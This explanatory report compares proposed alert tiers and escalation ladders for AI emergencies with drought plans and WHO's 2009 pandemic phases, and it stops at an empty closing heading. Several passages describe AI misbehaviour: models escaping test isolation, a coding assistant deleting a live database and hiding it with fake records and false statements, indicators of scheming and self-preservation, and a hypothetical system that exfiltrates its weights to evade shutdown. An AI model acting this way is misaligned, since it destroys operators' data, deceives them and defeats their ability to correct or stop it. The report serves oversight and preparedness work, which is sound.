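# Tiered alert levels and escalation ladders for AI emergencies

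## What is a tiered alert system, and what would one for AI contain?

A tiered alert system sorts an emergency into one of a few declared levels, called tiers, and ties each tier to measures that the people responsible have agreed on in advance. Armed forces use such systems to set their readiness, and health agencies use them to mark the course of a pandemic. Grid operators use them to ration electricity, and cities use them to ration water. The ordered set of tiers, with the rules for moving up and down, is called an escalation ladder.

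Agreeing early is meant to avoid two failures, paralysis and overreaction. Paralysis happens when officials see a danger coming but haven't settled what to do or who decides, and so let the easier options lapse. Overreaction means using far more power than an event warrants, or refusing to give it back. The Cato Institute, in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, expects overreaction to be a real temptation with AI. Legislators wrote many US state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and many of those statutes let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property once an emergency is in force.

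The question became practical for AI in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. By mid-October, the British government was working out how to respond to such incidents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). By then, the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) had issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

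### The five parts of a ladder

A working ladder has five parts. The tiers are its ordered, declared states. A trigger is the observation or threshold that justifies or forces a change of tier. Attached measures are the restrictions and actions that a tier activates. The declaring authority is the person, body or automatic device that may change the tier. De-escalation rules determine when a tier comes down and its measures end.

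Texas law requires most of the items on this list in drought plans. The Texas Administrative Code obliges wholesale water suppliers to write plans that contain procedures for starting and ending each stage, specific measures for each stage and numerical targets for water savings. The City of Glenn Heights' plan cites a matching requirement for retail suppliers. Local governments decide who can activate a stage. The City of Round Rock (2024) directs its city manager to do so once he determines that public health, safety and welfare require it.

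Corpus Christi, on the Gulf coast, supplies water to about 500,000 people and a cluster of refineries and chemical plants. In 2026 it came close enough to running out to strain its escalation ladder, and the trigger was the part that held up best. A "Level 1 Water Emergency" begins when the city is within 180 days of being unable to meet demand, according to KRIS 6 News in *Draft presentation obtained by KRIS 6 projects Corpus Christi water emergency*. In the spring, officials expected to reach that point in September 2026. After rain in June they moved the date to September 2027, as KEDT reported in *Rainfall pushes out Corpus Christi water curtailment timeline* (2026). Without a numerical threshold, officials would have had to reconsider what counts as an emergency with every new forecast.

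The attached measures were much less settled. The draft plan recommended a 30% cut for all customers, but the city manager then announced 25%. According to the draft, surcharges might be the only tool against large users at Level 1, but about ten industrial customers had bought an exemption from surcharges years earlier. For households, the last step was disconnection, which the mayor said she "could never support", according to Texas Public Radio's *Corpus Christi plans to declare a 'water emergency.' What does that mean?* (2026). The head of the local industry association told KRIS 6 News that after more than a year of talks he still did not know what his allocation would be or how anyone would enforce it. People who hear that such a tier is in force learn that conditions are bad but very little about what they must do.

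The tiers themselves caused part of that confusion. The old plan had four stages, and the industrial exemption covered all of them. A revision replaced Stage 4 with the Level 1 emergency, and the city manager then argued that the exemption no longer applied because nothing in the updated documents extended it to the new category (KRIS 6 News, *City reverses course on residential water baseline*). A newcomer might also assume that Level 1 is milder than Stage 3, when it is more serious.

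It was also unclear who would have final authority. FOX 26 Houston reported in *Corpus Christi braces for water crisis as reserves hit record lows* that Governor Greg Abbott accused the city of being unable to make a decision and threatened a state takeover, while the city dismissed talk of an imminent crisis as misinformation. When two authorities claim the power to act, residents cannot know whose declaration counts, and each authority has some reason to wait for the other.

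The reservoirs rose, and in August 2026 the city stepped down from Stage 3 to Stage 2 after 596 days, according to Rackley (2026), in *Corpus Christi ends 18-month Stage 3 water restrictions*. Without a procedure for ending a stage, the restrictions might well have outlasted the drought, since any official who lifts them early takes the blame if the rain stops. The city had months of warning, but participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI systems may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That would leave much less time to decide on measures late.

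### AI terms, and the measures a tier could switch on

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Training produces model weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how a model responds to input. Running the trained model to get a response is called inference. Much inference takes place in data centres owned by cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power, so a cloud provider may be able to stop a model that it did not build. Anyone else who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can also run the model, and an order to the developer would not stop them. That is why Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft of weights could seriously undermine a government's response.

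An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. NIST, NSA and CISA define agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a specified goal. (Their document uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official vocabulary, as ExecutiveGov explains in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an agent misbehaves because an attacker has slipped instructions into its input, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

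Loss of control is harder to define. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. IST's *Q&A* (2026) defines it more loosely, as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the undesired results. In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the phrase has entered Californian legislation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several companies' policies without a shared, usable meaning. The strict definition suits only the top tier of a ladder. Lower tiers have to respond to control incidents and near-misses, because by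 the time the strict definition is met, regaining control is already extremely costly or impossible.

Tiers could trigger increasingly strong measures, starting with closer monitoring of what agents do. The next measures limit who may use a model, which tools and data its agents may reach, which network addresses they may contact, and whether they may message one another. Stronger measures include halting a training run, delaying a release (Tech.eu reports that Anthropic held back the full release of one model in 2026), reducing computing power, withdrawing the model from some or all customers, and shutting down the agents or the model itself. Gruetzemacher also lists measures outside the developer's own facilities, including cutting off computing centres and sections of the network and, as a last resort, shutting down power supply and industrial production, which would do catastrophic harm.

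A company that followed the US practices would already have several parts of a ladder, including triggers, measures and conditions for coming back down. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, to build ways of stopping agents quickly, and to establish criteria and severity scores for incidents. Before agents restart, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. But the company would still have no tiers that outsiders would recognise, because the agencies list incident severity scores among their areas for future work.

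### Severity scales, alert levels and capability thresholds

Writers on AI emergencies use "level", "class" and "tier" for different things, and two scales with the same numbers may be unrelated.

A severity scale grades an event by how much harm it has done or could do. In August 2026 IST placed three recent incidents at Level 2 of its Loss of Control Risk Schema. IST calls the schema's levels "warning levels", but in this use they work as a severity scale, because no restriction follows from Level 2. IST advises policymakers and developers to pay attention, ask questions and help clarify what happened.

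An alert level sets out how people should behave from now on. It can rise before any harm has occurred. Corpus Christi, for example, would declare Level 1 half a year before a projected water shortfall. An incident that did great damage may score high for severity but give no reason to raise the alert level if it is over, understood and unlikely to recur.

An escalation ladder orders responses from mildest to harshest, so that milder ones have a chance to work before harsher ones are used. A trigger is the rule needed to connect the grade of an event to a rung on the ladder. Gruetzemacher links the two directly, with three classes of containment measures in proportion to the severity of the incident.

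A capability threshold grades a model before anything has gone wrong. The developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worked through this kind of grading in some detail. Its tiers are categories of expected harm, which takes in both likelihood and severity, and each tier has mitigations specified beforehand. In the paper's illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% respectively might both be unacceptable.

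This is more than most developers were measuring when the memo appeared. They usually tested what a model can do, such as how much more it helps a person synthesise a dangerous biological agent than a simple internet search does, and set the threshold on the result. Caputo and colleagues accept that such tests are relatively simple to run, but object that they can miss risks from models with uneven abilities, leave out the harm that would follow if safeguards failed, and show only the least a model can do. They would rather use numerical estimates where the evidence allows, representative scenarios where it does not, and capability tests where even scenarios are impractical. Numerical estimates suit cyberattacks, because defenders already record and report many of them. Loss of control is the emergency that most concerns the designers of AI alert systems, but its possible outcomes vary too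 much for numerical estimates, which makes it among the hardest to grade in advance.

The memo adds safety buffers, margins for error that keep a borderline system from being placed in too low a tier. The buffers grow with the uncertainty of the measurement and with the height of the tier. Developers would forecast a model's tier before training, from its design, data and computing power, then test it at checkpoints, after the main training run, after later refinement and, if circumstances change, after release. A newly discovered way around the safeguards could move an unchanged model into a higher tier. In this respect a risk tier resembles an alert level, because new outside information can change it. But the new tier determines only what protection that model needs. It does not determine who should restrict what during an incident, particularly one that involves several developers' systems.

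Caputo and colleagues also describe two ways of attaching measures to a tier, and both apply to alert systems. A regulator can mandate particular mitigations regardless of cost, or it can require the company to reduce risk to an acceptable level and let it choose how. The second approach is cheaper and more flexible, but the regulator has to trust the company's estimates. Water plans use both approaches, for example by banning lawn watering and requiring a 25% cut in water use. Mandating particular measures looks safer in an emergency, since nobody will have time to check a company's estimates.

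The memo argues that companies have the expertise to set the tiers, but that public deliberation and government should determine how much risk society accepts, and that competition gives companies a motive to cut corners. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would give the task to NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. They would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, based on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Those levels would still classify the model rather than an unfolding emergency, just as a laboratory's biosafety level stays the same when someone drops a flask, and its staff need a separate evacuation plan.

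## Which tier schemes have been proposed for AI emergencies?

As of July 2025, no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND. Developers had published safety frameworks but had not agreed on a consistent way to escalate risks. Governments had no common framework either, and early warning came mainly from developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write and practise escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting.

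Reporting rules have since become fairly specific. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The EU deadlines get shorter as incidents get worse, so they form a very simple escalation ladder, but they only require a report and don't specify what officials should do after reading it.

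One early proposal for a full ladder, now only of historical interest, was the AI Development Readiness Condition, or AI-DRC. It took its numbering from DEFCON, the US military's readiness scale, and would have run from 5, for AI in its infancy, down to 1, for imminent threats. The proposal included no criteria for any level and left researchers and governments to work them out. Because the scale would have tracked the technology's progress, the alert would have become more serious as AI improved, even if nothing had gone wrong.

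### Six warning levels without measures

IST published a far more detailed scale in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts indications and warning, a method US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts first decide which behaviours would signal trouble, and call these indicators. An indication is documented evidence that one of those behaviours has occurred.

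The scale has seven indicators. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend while appearing to comply. Manipulation means finding and exploiting vulnerable users or settings with weak oversight. Deception means systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission. Self-preserving behaviour means trying to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition means using tools, networks, permissions or human help that the operator has not allowed. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a wrong objective that happened to produce good results in training, as when a chatbot trained to satisfy users learns to agree with everything they say. Model and behaviour drift is a gradual decline in a system's reliability and compliance with safety rules over repeated updates and long use.

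Operators can log some of these behaviours. Unauthorised resource acquisition, for example, may show up as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission. Scheming is harder to catch because the system behaves well when it detects a test. The levels depend on where signs of these behaviours appear, how often, and in what combination.

| Level | Colour and label | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
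| 0 | White, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real-world use |
| 1 | Green, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Isolated incidents in real-world use, or several research findings on the same indicator; the behaviour remains sporadic |
| 3 | Orange, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; and/or earlier anomalies becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
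| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or an AI system successfully pursuing misaligned objectives on its own, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

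The summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* and the web page presenting the report both refer to five warning levels but list six. Presumably the organisation does not count the baseline. The inconsistency would matter more in an emergency, when two people who had learned different totals might disagree about how close they were to the top level.

The criteria are a larger problem, as one of the report's own cases shows. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. It then generated more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which would put it at Level 2. But it also involved concealment and measurable harm, and they link this pattern of behaviour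 to indicators of deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those are all criteria for Level 4. The level depends on whether a case must meet every Level 4 criterion or only one, and the "and/or" in the list leaves that unclear.

It is also unclear whether the levels grade individual events or the whole AI industry. IST later placed three incidents at Level 2, which suggests that they grade events, but the first criterion for Level 3 is a pattern across deployments, which no single event can meet. If the levels grade the industry, Levels 0 and 1 are already ruled out, because the report documents indications in real-world use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level.

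An industry-wide level would also be too easy to raise. The report counts insecure code as evidence of goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Insecure code is a widespread problem, and on a literal reading it could satisfy Level 3 by itself. Few officials would want to declare a high risk of losing control of AI on that basis.

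The scale also has no time limit after which an old indication stops counting, and no test that a developer could pass to show that a problem is fixed. An industry-wide level could therefore rise as evidence accumulated, but there would be no clear basis for lowering it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their system of warning levels sets thresholds for an escalated response. They cite as models the UK's terrorism threat levels, DEFCON, the World Health Organization's pandemic phases and the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema. But they attach no measure to any level and do not say who may declare one, although an emergency plan should be most specific on these points. Their most specific threshold is the point beyond which people can restore systems to a safe state only by destructive means. They leave concrete measures to later publications.

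They also acknowledge three limits. Control may fail in unforeseen ways that the indicators miss. By Level 4, the systems involved may already be in use at scale. And because AI systems act faster than people can respond, there may be too little time at the highest levels to contain a problem after detecting it. The last two limits suggest that most of the useful work has to happen at Levels 2 and 3, while the evidence is still patchy, so people most need to know in advance what to do at those levels.

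### Classes named after their response

Gruetzemacher starts with the measures, building on the taxonomy in a playbook by Apollo Research. His scheme covers catastrophic loss of control and leaves out detection and verification, which he considers crucial but beyond its scope. He also cites several other response frameworks, so the schemes here are only a selection.

He first separates incidents in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is extremely costly. A response plan cannot help when control is impossible to regain, so he would try to make such incidents recoverable in advance. For example, large power systems could keep physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack cannot bypass. Costly but recoverable incidents need a response, and he bases the response on the cause.

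In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Because the system may adapt to whatever people do, Gruetzemacher proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, each requiring approval from a higher level of authority than the last. Officials would hold each step until they had verified that the threat was gone. He takes the structure from nuclear strategy, where escalation ladders served partly to signal resolve to an opponent. His ladder is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and properly authorized.

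Accidental incidents arise from interactions between AI systems or from people's dependence on them. Many agents might enter a feedback loop that runs too fast for anyone to supervise, as in a stock market flash crash. Nothing is resisting the response, so disconnecting the systems should stop the process. For these cases Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt the process automatically at a preset limit and which operators can reset quickly. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. He thinks organisations could install them now with fairly little political difficulty, since markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use them, whereas preparations for the escalatory steps would need national-security authorisation.

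Choosing the wrong approach could be harmful. Operators who mistook an adversarial system for an accident might reset the breaker and release the system. Officials who mistook an accident for an attack might keep a network down for weeks, even though disconnecting it had already ended the fault. Gruetzemacher writes that one accidental scenario, in which deeply embedded AI systems begin to coordinate without any plan, would resemble adversarial action. He acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would tell the two apart.

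Both kinds of incident have three classes. Class 0 incidents do not merit significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, and the measures for them may affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 incidents merit such restrictions, and Class 2 incidents merit widespread emergency shutdown.

| Class | Adversarial incidents: escalatory steps | Accidental incidents: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
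| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; deploying AI as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches; isolated environments; points at which a person must approve an action |
| 1 | Splitting up or shutting down networks; denying computing power; a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks; emergency controls on computing power |
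| 2 | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome | Shutdowns across several countries; cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The definitions are circular. Shutting down the national network is justified in a Class 1 incident, and a Class 1 incident is defined as one that merits measures such as shutting down the network. A minister therefore can't use the class to decide whether to order a shutdown. Once she has decided, the class is a useful label because others can see from it which measures to expect.

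As a partial solution, Gruetzemacher writes that officials would ideally set a damage threshold for moving to Class 1 or Class 2, at roughly the amount of damage that the measures themselves would cause. The class would then be based on damage rather than on the response it merits. But if a network shutdown would cost $10 billion, officials who applied this literally would wait until the AI system had done about $10 billion of damage. By then they might have missed the best chance to contain it.

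One of his own scenarios, the self-exfiltration window, shows why. A highly capable system has recently begun to operate independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. It is vulnerable for a short time and may have done almost no harm. Officials would do better to compare the cost of the measure with the harm it is likely to prevent. A 10% chance of preventing $500 billion of damage is worth $50 billion on average, enough to justify a $10 billion shutdown before any damage has occurred. But someone has to estimate the 10%, and the framework offers little help because it leaves out detection and verification.

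For Class 2, Gruetzemacher weighs the cost of shutdown against the threat, not against past damage. He also requires very high confidence that the threat is real, and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such confidence may not come quickly, and that the people who control the infrastructure may be unreachable. He suggests they might therefore need standing instructions to shut it down if no other orders arrive. Such instructions make paralysis less likely, but a communications failure alone could then trigger a catastrophic shutdown.

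He sorts incidents further with two grids. One plots an adversarial system's strategic capability against how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. The other plots the speed and interdependence of an accidental incident against the same embeddedness scale. These dimensions are closer to things responders could observe. With measurable cut-offs, which they don't yet have, they might replace the circular definitions. The prescribed automatic breaker also suits one accidental scenario badly. In "slow capture", human skills and oversight erode gradually over years, and it is hard to see what would trip the breaker.

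The column for accidental incidents also has problems. Its rows correspond to measures at the level of a facility, a country and the world, so they track where a measure applies more than how severe the incident is. An accident within one country could be worse than one that crosses several borders. An emergency shutdown by a regulator also needs an official's decision, so it is effectively an escalatory step. Gruetzemacher himself doubts that automatic breakers suit most Class 2 incidents, given the harm a false alarm would do.

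His framework is strongest on de-escalation. He separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Lifting restrictions after containment alone could restart the emergency. In his example, an AI system divides its weights among consumer devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when reports indicate that governments are relaxing their restrictions. Waiting for neutralisation in adversarial incidents is a demanding rule, because nobody may be able to prove that every hidden copy is gone, and each extra day of a major shutdown adds to the damage. After a circuit breaker trips, he would bring systems back in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis before normal operation.

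### China's severity levels and response stages

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security among the dangers to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September TC260, the government's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which apply to ordinary services as well as possible catastrophes. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and four levels of severity. The level depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and how serious the business losses are, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

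The guidelines also divide the response into four stages, which LexisNexis lists as preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling, and review and improvement. The stages follow one another in time and are separate from the severity levels, so a minor incident and a disaster would both go through handling and review. The structure comes from the country's Emergency Response Law, which authorities have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents.

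According to BABL AI's *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, the December 2024 draft of the Chinese scheme called for responses that vary with severity and include suspending a service or adjusting a system, which providers can prepare in advance. Business losses, however, reflect the seriousness of a data leak better than that of an early loss of control. An agent that got around its restrictions without disrupting the service might be ranked low at the point when it was easiest to stop. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing AI rules mainly address harmful content and security, and cover catastrophic risk less.

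Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies, in which developers set out their capability thresholds and safeguards, for the prevention and early-warning phases. Before offering a model to the public, Chinese providers must already document their training data and monitoring plans and pass an assessment covering 31 risks. The proposal would add tests for catastrophic risk and require a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current ability. Regular testing would provide early warning, much as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

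In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary Chinese framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

The case for making such policies compulsory is fairly strong. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025 eight had not, including all three Chinese companies that Zhang and colleagues name among the signatories. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A regulator could refuse to register a model whose developer had no policy, though the regulator would still rely heavily on the developer's own tests.

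Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and accept that the response and recovery phases need other measures. They suggest some, such as restricting access to a dangerous model or having computing providers cut off its hardware, but do not assign them to the four severity levels. A provider would still have to decide during the incident which measures to use.

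### Combining the schemes

IST's scale has triggers but no measures, and Gruetzemacher's measures, which lack usable triggers, would fill little of that gap. His strict definition of loss of control fits only the top of the scale, roughly Level 5, so most of his measures would belong there and Levels 1 to 4 would remain almost empty. Most of the missing measures are ones a developer or cloud provider could easily take, such as restricting an agent's network access. A combined ladder would still need someone with the authority to declare a level.

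| Scheme | Tiers | Triggers | Attached measures | Declaring authority | De-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | Six warning levels, 0 to 5 | Indications in research and real-world use; criteria overlap | None | None | None |
| Gruetzemacher | Three classes, 0 to 2 | A suggested damage threshold; no method of detection | Separate lists for adversarial and accidental incidents | Higher approval for each escalatory step, but no named offices; automatic devices for many accidents | Verified removal of the threat; restart in safe mode |
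| TC260 guidelines | Four severity levels | Importance of services and data, business losses and other factors | Responses that vary with severity, including suspension (2024 draft) | Providers handle incidents | Review after handling |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability thresholds, with no fixed number | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards that the developer names in advance | Developers apply their policies; regulators control registration | None |
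| AI-DRC | Five conditions, 5 to 1 | None beyond the general progress of AI | General suggestions, not assigned to levels | None | None |

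## What did the pandemic alert phases of 2009 measure?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the pandemic phases of the World Health Organization (WHO) as one of the models for their AI warning levels. WHO introduced the phases in 1999 and first used them in a pandemic in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world. The phases measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people.

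### Six phases, defined by spread

An influenza pandemic begins when an animal virus to which most people have no immunity starts to pass easily from person to person. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) divided the lead-up to that point, and what follows it, into six phases.

| Phase | Trigger | Main attached measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Countries write and rehearse plans |
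| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | Sporadic cases or small clusters in people, but no sustained community outbreaks | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified human-to-human transmission that can sustain community outbreaks | The affected country attempts rapid containment; others get ready |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans; others prepare to do so soon |
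| 6 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least one country of another region as well | As in phase 5 |

WHO divides the world into six regions. Mexico and the United States are in the same region, so outbreaks in those two countries alone could raise the alert to phase 5 but no higher.

WHO planned to grade severity separately from the phases, as mild, intermediate or severe, using signs such as the share of patients who died. The grade was meant to help governments decide whether to take disruptive measures. But WHO advised caution in linking a global grade to national action, because countries differ in how much disease they have and how well they can respond. Measures therefore depended mainly on the phases, which did not measure severity.

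This arrangement made more sense for the virus planners had expected. H5N1 bird flu rarely spread between people but killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections, according to *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review for WHO by outside experts. If such a virus began to spread easily, officials could assume that many people would die. H1N1 spread easily, but most people who caught it did not need hospital care.

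### From phase 3 to phase 6

WHO posted the new guidance on its website on 25 April 2009. That afternoon an emergency committee met to discuss H1N1 outbreaks in Mexico and the United States. On its advice Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared a public health emergency of international concern, a separate alert under the International Health Regulations (IHR). The committee wanted more information before changing the phase, so the pandemic phase stayed at 3.

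Two days later, with confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom too, Chan moved to phase 4. Its main measure was rapid containment, which meant using antiviral drugs, isolation and quarantine to stop the virus where it first appeared. Modelling suggested that health workers would have at most three weeks to do this. On the night of the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told reporters that the virus had already spread too widely to contain.

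Chan declared phase 5 on 29 April, when there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. WHO then began sending about three million courses of the antiviral oseltamivir to Mexico and 71 poorer countries. Roche, the manufacturer, had donated the drugs for a containment operation and agreed to change the terms of the donation. The first shipments arrived on 7 May and the last on 25 May. WHO's review committee said the shipments were fast because the drugs were already packed and staff had rehearsed the shipping procedures.

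WHO took much longer to declare phase 6. At the World Health Assembly in May, several governments pleaded with the organization not to declare it without good evidence of sustained transmission in more countries. John Mackenzie, who chaired the emergency committee, later explained that the move had "a number of ramifications" and that members wanted to be "absolutely certain". By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, on the committee's unanimous advice.

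Eight of the committee's 15 members, and one adviser, later answered questions from the reviewers. Some thought the declaration had come too late, and none thought it premature. Although the trigger formally depended only on where the virus was spreading, governments and advisers demanded stronger evidence because they knew what the declaration would set off.

WHO tried to explain that a higher phase did not mean a worse illness. Two days before the declaration, Fukuda acknowledged that people would expect a move up the scale to mean "that the level of concern should go up", but said it meant only wider spread. Chan called the pandemic moderate when she announced phase 6. Still, it is hard to tell the public both that an alert has reached its highest level and that most patients will recover without treatment.

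### What phase 6 set off

Countries that already had outbreaks were supposed to carry out their national plans in both phase 5 and phase 6. WHO's formal recommendations also barely changed. It advised countries to keep borders open and watch for unusual illness, and sick people to delay travel.

The declaration of phase 6 was costly because it activated some of the agreements that some rich countries had made in advance to buy pandemic vaccine. The first vaccines were ready in late September, about 20 weeks after laboratories isolated the virus. By the time supplies were plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest, and trials had shown that most people needed one dose rather than the two planners had expected. Some governments were left with unused vaccine, while donated vaccine did not start reaching poorer countries until late February 2010.

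The illness also proved milder than many experts had feared. In August 2009, US presidential advisers described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle and top of that range were five times higher than later estimates.

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. Some said it had rushed to phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers and had quietly changed the definition of a pandemic to make this possible. In December 2009 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, called for an investigation. By January 2010 critics were calling the pandemic "fake", and in June an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* criticised conflicts of interest among WHO's advisers.

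### What the Fineberg review found

The charge about the definition had some basis. On 4 May 2009 WHO removed from its website a statement that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO said the wording described a lethal H5N1 pandemic. The review committee accepted this explanation but criticised WHO for making the change without notice, which invited suspicion.

The committee also concluded that WHO could reasonably claim not to have changed its definition, because none of its guidelines had explicitly defined a pandemic by its severity. This seems generous, because the 1999 plan included what reads very much like a severity condition. Under that plan, WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus had spread between countries and disease patterns indicated that serious illness and death were likely in at least one segment of the population. In the 2005 plan, severity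 was only one of several factors for distinguishing phases 3, 4 and 5, and by 2009 it was no longer among the criteria.

But the timing makes a plot unlikely. WHO began the last revision in November 2007, about 17 months before the outbreak. H1N1 might also have met the 1999 condition, since 87% of the Americans it killed were under 65 and the risk of death for working-age adults was 12 times higher than in seasonal influenza.

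The reviewers looked for commercial influence by interviewing WHO staff, advisers and industry representatives and reading internal documents. They found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to, though such an inquiry cannot rule out influence through private conversations. WHO's delay in declaring phase 6 is stronger evidence against commercial influence, because an agency trying to activate vaccine contracts would have had little reason to wait.

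WHO handled its advisers' interests badly, however. It kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret until 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. It then disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO had considered serious enough to exclude anyone. Mackenzie defended the secrecy, saying it protected members from pressure by companies and governments. WHO's review committee sympathised, but concluded that WHO should have published the names from the start. It recommended that WHO disclose future members' relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them.

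The reviewers defended WHO against the charge of overstating the danger, arguing that critics should judge it by what it knew at the time. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Severity was still very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine.

They did fault WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity. Officials used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for a patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic. Better definitions alone would not have solved the problem. Early in the outbreak, Mexico hospitalised every case to slow the spread, so its hospital figures reflected policy as well as illness. Intensive care rates depended on how many beds a country had. The United States had a five-point index based on the share of patients who died, but WHO had decided before the pandemic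 that a fixed index would not work across so many different countries.

WHO's review committee recommended measuring severity with a "basket of indicators", including hospitalisation rates, deaths and the strain on health systems, and stating how uncertain each estimate was. Countries would practise using these measures on ordinary influenza every year. Spread would still define a pandemic, but severity would help officials decide how to respond. The committee also called the six phases needlessly complex, because there were more phases than distinct responses, and suggested three: baseline, alert and pandemic. The World Health Assembly urged member states to support the committee's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

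### The simpler phases of 2013

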